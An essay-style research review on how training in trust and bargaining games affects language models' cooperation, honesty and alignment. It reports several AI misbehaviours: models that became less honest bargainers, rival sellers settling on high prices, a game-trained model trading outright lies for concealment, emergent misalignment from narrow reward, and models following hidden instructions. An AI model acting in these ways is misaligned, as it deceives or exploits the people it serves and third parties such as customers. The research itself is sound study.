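The copy was not consistently selfish either, since a purely selfish trustee would never return anything in a single round. It returned money in 66% to 82% of cases when keeping it was worth 90 points, but in only 24% to 40% when keeping it was worth 80. Temptation alone would have produced the opposite pattern. The trustor also lost more in the 90-point games, so the copy may have been sparing the trustor a larger loss. Alternatively, training on one game may have made its behaviour in another erratic.

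Training an agent for its own gain can make it less trustworthy. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training either the buyer or the seller for its own benefit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, although the reward did not specifically encourage deception. When one model learned by playing both sides, the outcome was one-sided and the two players were worse off in total than before training. Zheng and colleagues' agents also learned from self-interest but became cooperative, so the incentives in training seem to matter more than whether an agent learned from self-interest.

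### The costs of trusting too readily

A more trusting AI can be worse for the people it works for. In one of Lu and colleagues' games, the trustor received 30 points for keeping the money, 50 if the trustee shared and 10 otherwise. Only 18% of the human trustees shared, so sending the money would earn 0.18 × 50 + 0.82 × 10 = 17.2 points on average, compared with 30 for keeping it. The original GPT-4o nevertheless sent money 98% of the time, and it predicted that 60% of trustees would share. An assistant that invested someone's savings this way would leave its client worse off on average.

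*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites related findings that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit. Attackers can also benefit from a model's trust. Lasnier and colleagues' models were less likely to follow hidden instructions when steering made them less trusting.

Cooperation between AI agents can also harm people outside the game, such as customers who pay higher prices. Lu and colleagues had two copies of the original GPT-4o set prices as rival sellers. The models settled on prices between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93, even with a prompt that encouraged competition. High prices last only if each seller trusts, in Gambetta's sense, that the other will not undercut it.

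Selective trust is a better aim. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes small language models trained to play several games, including one called Trust-and-Split. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with other cooperative partners, but avoided being exploited by partners that had learned to do so. Selective trust protects whoever relies on the agent, but it also increases the agent's own earnings, so it is not evidence that the agent cares about its partner.

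### Whether behaviour learned in games carries over

Values should affect what an agent does outside the game it trained on. Lu and colleagues report that finetuning on only 400 examples about payoffs improved results on benchmarks for social bias, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and unnecessary refusals, with little change in factual accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that training on games can improve behaviour elsewhere.

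It is less clear that the preferences in the examples caused the improvement. The examples also taught step-by-step reasoning, which alone might improve results on these benchmarks. If the self-interested copy improved as much as the moral one, concern for others could not explain the improvement. Training another copy on equally long calculations without a second player would help test whether the reasoning was responsible.

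The benchmarks may also miss how agents behave when they interact strategically, which is the behaviour that matters most here. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) argues that existing safety benchmarks do not capture failures in these interactions, and builds its own tests from games set in high-stakes situations.

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars. The original model and both finetuned copies always judged that a car should sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians. But the self-interested copy's willingness to buy a car that would save the most lives averaged 87.5 out of 100 if a coworker would be in the car with it and 20 if a family member would. The moral copy's averages were 67 and 66. Models that gave the same moral judgement therefore differed in their willingness to buy such a car when they imagined being personally affected.

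The self-interested copy's answers averaged 20, with a standard deviation of 40. It would produce those figures if it answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest, so the average may reflect an unstable preference rather than a weak one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested whether playing games affects honesty. They trained a small Qwen model on three games in which some players hide their roles. The model first learned to imitate stronger models' winning moves, then learned through reinforcement learning based on whether it won or lost.

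A separate honesty test gave an assistant a reason to conceal bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after the imitation stage to 31% at the end of reinforcement learning, but partial lies, such as concealing or equivocating, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. A test that counted only outright lies would have made the model look better aligned. The games had rewarded accusations that nobody could disprove, and the model seems to have carried a preference for claims that are hard to disprove into the honesty test.

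The model's skills carried over unevenly to new games and opponents. After 180 rounds of training, it won 54% of matches in three games it had not trained on, up from 40% after the imitation stage. Another 60 rounds improved its results on the training games but lowered its win rate in the other three to 45%. When it played the hidden side, its win rate rose from 52% to 74% against the opponent it had trained with but stayed at 37.5% against an unfamiliar one.

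An apparent gain in cooperation can also disappear when the format of the game changes. *Coopshift* (2026) compared models at an early stage of training and at a later stage meant to align them with human preferences. In some games the later models cooperated more in single decisions, but this advantage could disappear when the models played repeatedly. On average, moving to repeated play shifted the comparison towards the earlier models in all five symmetric games.

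*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that rewarding a model for wrong answers in a narrow area could cause misaligned behaviour in many others. Training a model in a game could therefore affect its wider behaviour without improving it.

Trust and alignment scores can also diverge. The copies that Kumar and colleagues trained on documents about misaligned AI expected low returns from a person but scored about 85 out of 100 on the alignment test, far above the antisocial copies. In an exploratory analysis, Yan and colleagues found that more humanlike expectations correlated with greater safety risk.

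### Self-interested origins and stable dispositions

Someone who sees learned trust as evidence of aligned values could reply that human trust may also have grown from self-interest. Our ancestors may have trusted one another because cooperation helped them survive, and children may learn to trust partly because it benefits them. This would not make an adult's trust in a friend insincere, so a selfish origin does not rule out sincere trust in an artificial agent either.

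The reply is right about origins. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that learned to cooperate through mutual extortion, each pressing the other to behave better. The extortion would matter little if they kept cooperating at a cost to themselves after the pressure had gone. But the repayment example does not depend on how the agent acquired its behaviour. The trained agent stops sending money when it estimates that sending will no longer bring a return, whereas many people give money even when they know they can get nothing back.

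Another possible reply is that the stability of an agent's disposition matters more than its inner nature. A customer whose bank always returns her deposit may not care whether the bank wishes her well. This reply seems correct for many uses of AI, and it avoids the difficult question of whether a machine can feel goodwill.

However, it replaces a claim about values with a claim about reliability, which needs its own evidence. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research in which changing the story framing a game greatly changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs were identical. An agent that repays a "partner" and cheats a "counterparty" has no stable disposition to repay. Knowing why an agent behaves as it does also helps predict what it will do in untested situations. If a bank returns deposits only because an inspector is watching, its record is a poor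 guide to what it will do when the inspector leaves.

### Simulated people as training partners

This kind of research also has a practical motivation. Training an agent with real people is slow, expensive and possibly unsafe. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2023) proposes replacing the people with cognitive models, which are programs that reproduce how people make decisions.

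The idea was tested in the ultimatum game, where a learning agent proposed offers and a simulated responder accepted or rejected them. The responder accepted an offer if it estimated that the offer was better than expected, and a bad mood made it more averse to losses. The proposer learned by Thompson sampling, as in the trust game simulation, and ended up offering 50% to a responder in a neutral mood, 60% to one in a bad mood and 40% to one in a good mood.

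The proposer learned to offer happy responders less because they accept smaller offers. A proposer that valued fairness would not do this, although Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish describe the proposer as learning to behave fairly. An agent that could influence people's moods might learn to cheer them up before making a low offer.

Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) suggested in an earlier version of the paper that people may also choose offers by first trying them out on a mental model of the responder, though probably a simpler model than the agent's. If so, people and the agent would choose in more similar ways, but this would not show that they want the same thing.

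The proposal has some support as a training method. Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish describe a study by Carroll and colleagues that used a game based on *Overcooked*, in which players prepare meals together. Agents trained with copies of themselves played well together, but when paired with a model of a human player, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. This is a reason to doubt that Wu and colleagues' agents, which trained only with one another, would cooperate as well with people as they do with each other.

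An agent can also inherit errors from its simulated partner. These errors matter most near the return rate at which sending money breaks even, which is one third if the amount sent is tripled and the trustee returns all or nothing. If the simulated trustee returns everything 40% of the time but real trustees do so only 30% of the time, the agent learns to send all $10 and expects $12 back, but receives $9 on average. If the two rates were 80% and 70%, the same ten-point error would do no harm, because sending everything would be best at either rate.

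Learning can make the simulator's errors worse, because an agent that compares many possible actions is likely to favour those whose results the simulator overestimates. For example, if a simulated responder accepts an offer of $40 out of $100 nine times in ten, the proposer earns $54 on average, more than the $50 it gets from an equal split that the responder always accepts. If real people accept that offer only seven times in ten, the proposer earns $42 on average, so the agent would have learned to make unfair offers that also earn it less than an equal split.

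A simulated person may also be too consistent. In *Social contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), an assistant inferring the preferences of simulated users learned more slowly when a user's language did not match their behaviour, for example when an altruistic user was rude. An agent trained only with polite altruists might misjudge people who are kind but abrupt.

The trust game simulation depends very little on a model of human behaviour. Nobandegani and colleagues present it as an extension of this approach and also claim that it makes training safer, cheaper and faster. But their trustee repays with a fixed probability, so it has no moods or expectations from which the agent could learn about people.

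### Evidence for a narrower claim

Researchers could test a particular agent's trustworthiness by checking whether it returns money a person has entrusted to it, even when keeping the money would earn it more and the person could not find out. The agent should play single rounds as trustee with people, for a reward that it also pursues in other tasks. Researchers could increase what it gains by keeping the money and record when it stops repaying. They could then repeat the test with money that would go back to an unused account instead of a person. If the agent gave up more to repay the person than to repay the account, that would be evidence that it gives some weight to what happens to people, especially if it had not simply learned a rule about repaying them.

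The result should also hold outside the game. For instance, an agent that repays as a trustee should tell a customer about an overcharge even when its sales target gives it a reason to stay silent. The test would need to count both concealment and lying, because He and colleagues' model reduced one and increased the other.

Training directly for honesty may be more promising than training for trust. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports that general honesty finetuning reduced deception in strategic situations the models had not seen in training. With a further training method, the rate of deception that persisted under follow-up questions fell from 16% to 6% for single agents and from 30% to 15% for groups.

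Researchers could also test whether repaying at a cost predicts other aligned behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measured 37 behaviours related to alignment and found that they formed a general factor: models that did well on some tended to do well on others. If repaying at a cost predicted this factor, it would be useful evidence of how models behave outside the trust game. The comparison should use models of similar capability, because scores on many safety benchmarks largely reflect a model's capability.

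Such tests also require accurate records of the models' choices. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own results, in which the software had recorded default values as models' choices. In a trust game, if the software entered a zero for every answer it couldn't read, a formatting error would look like a refusal to repay.
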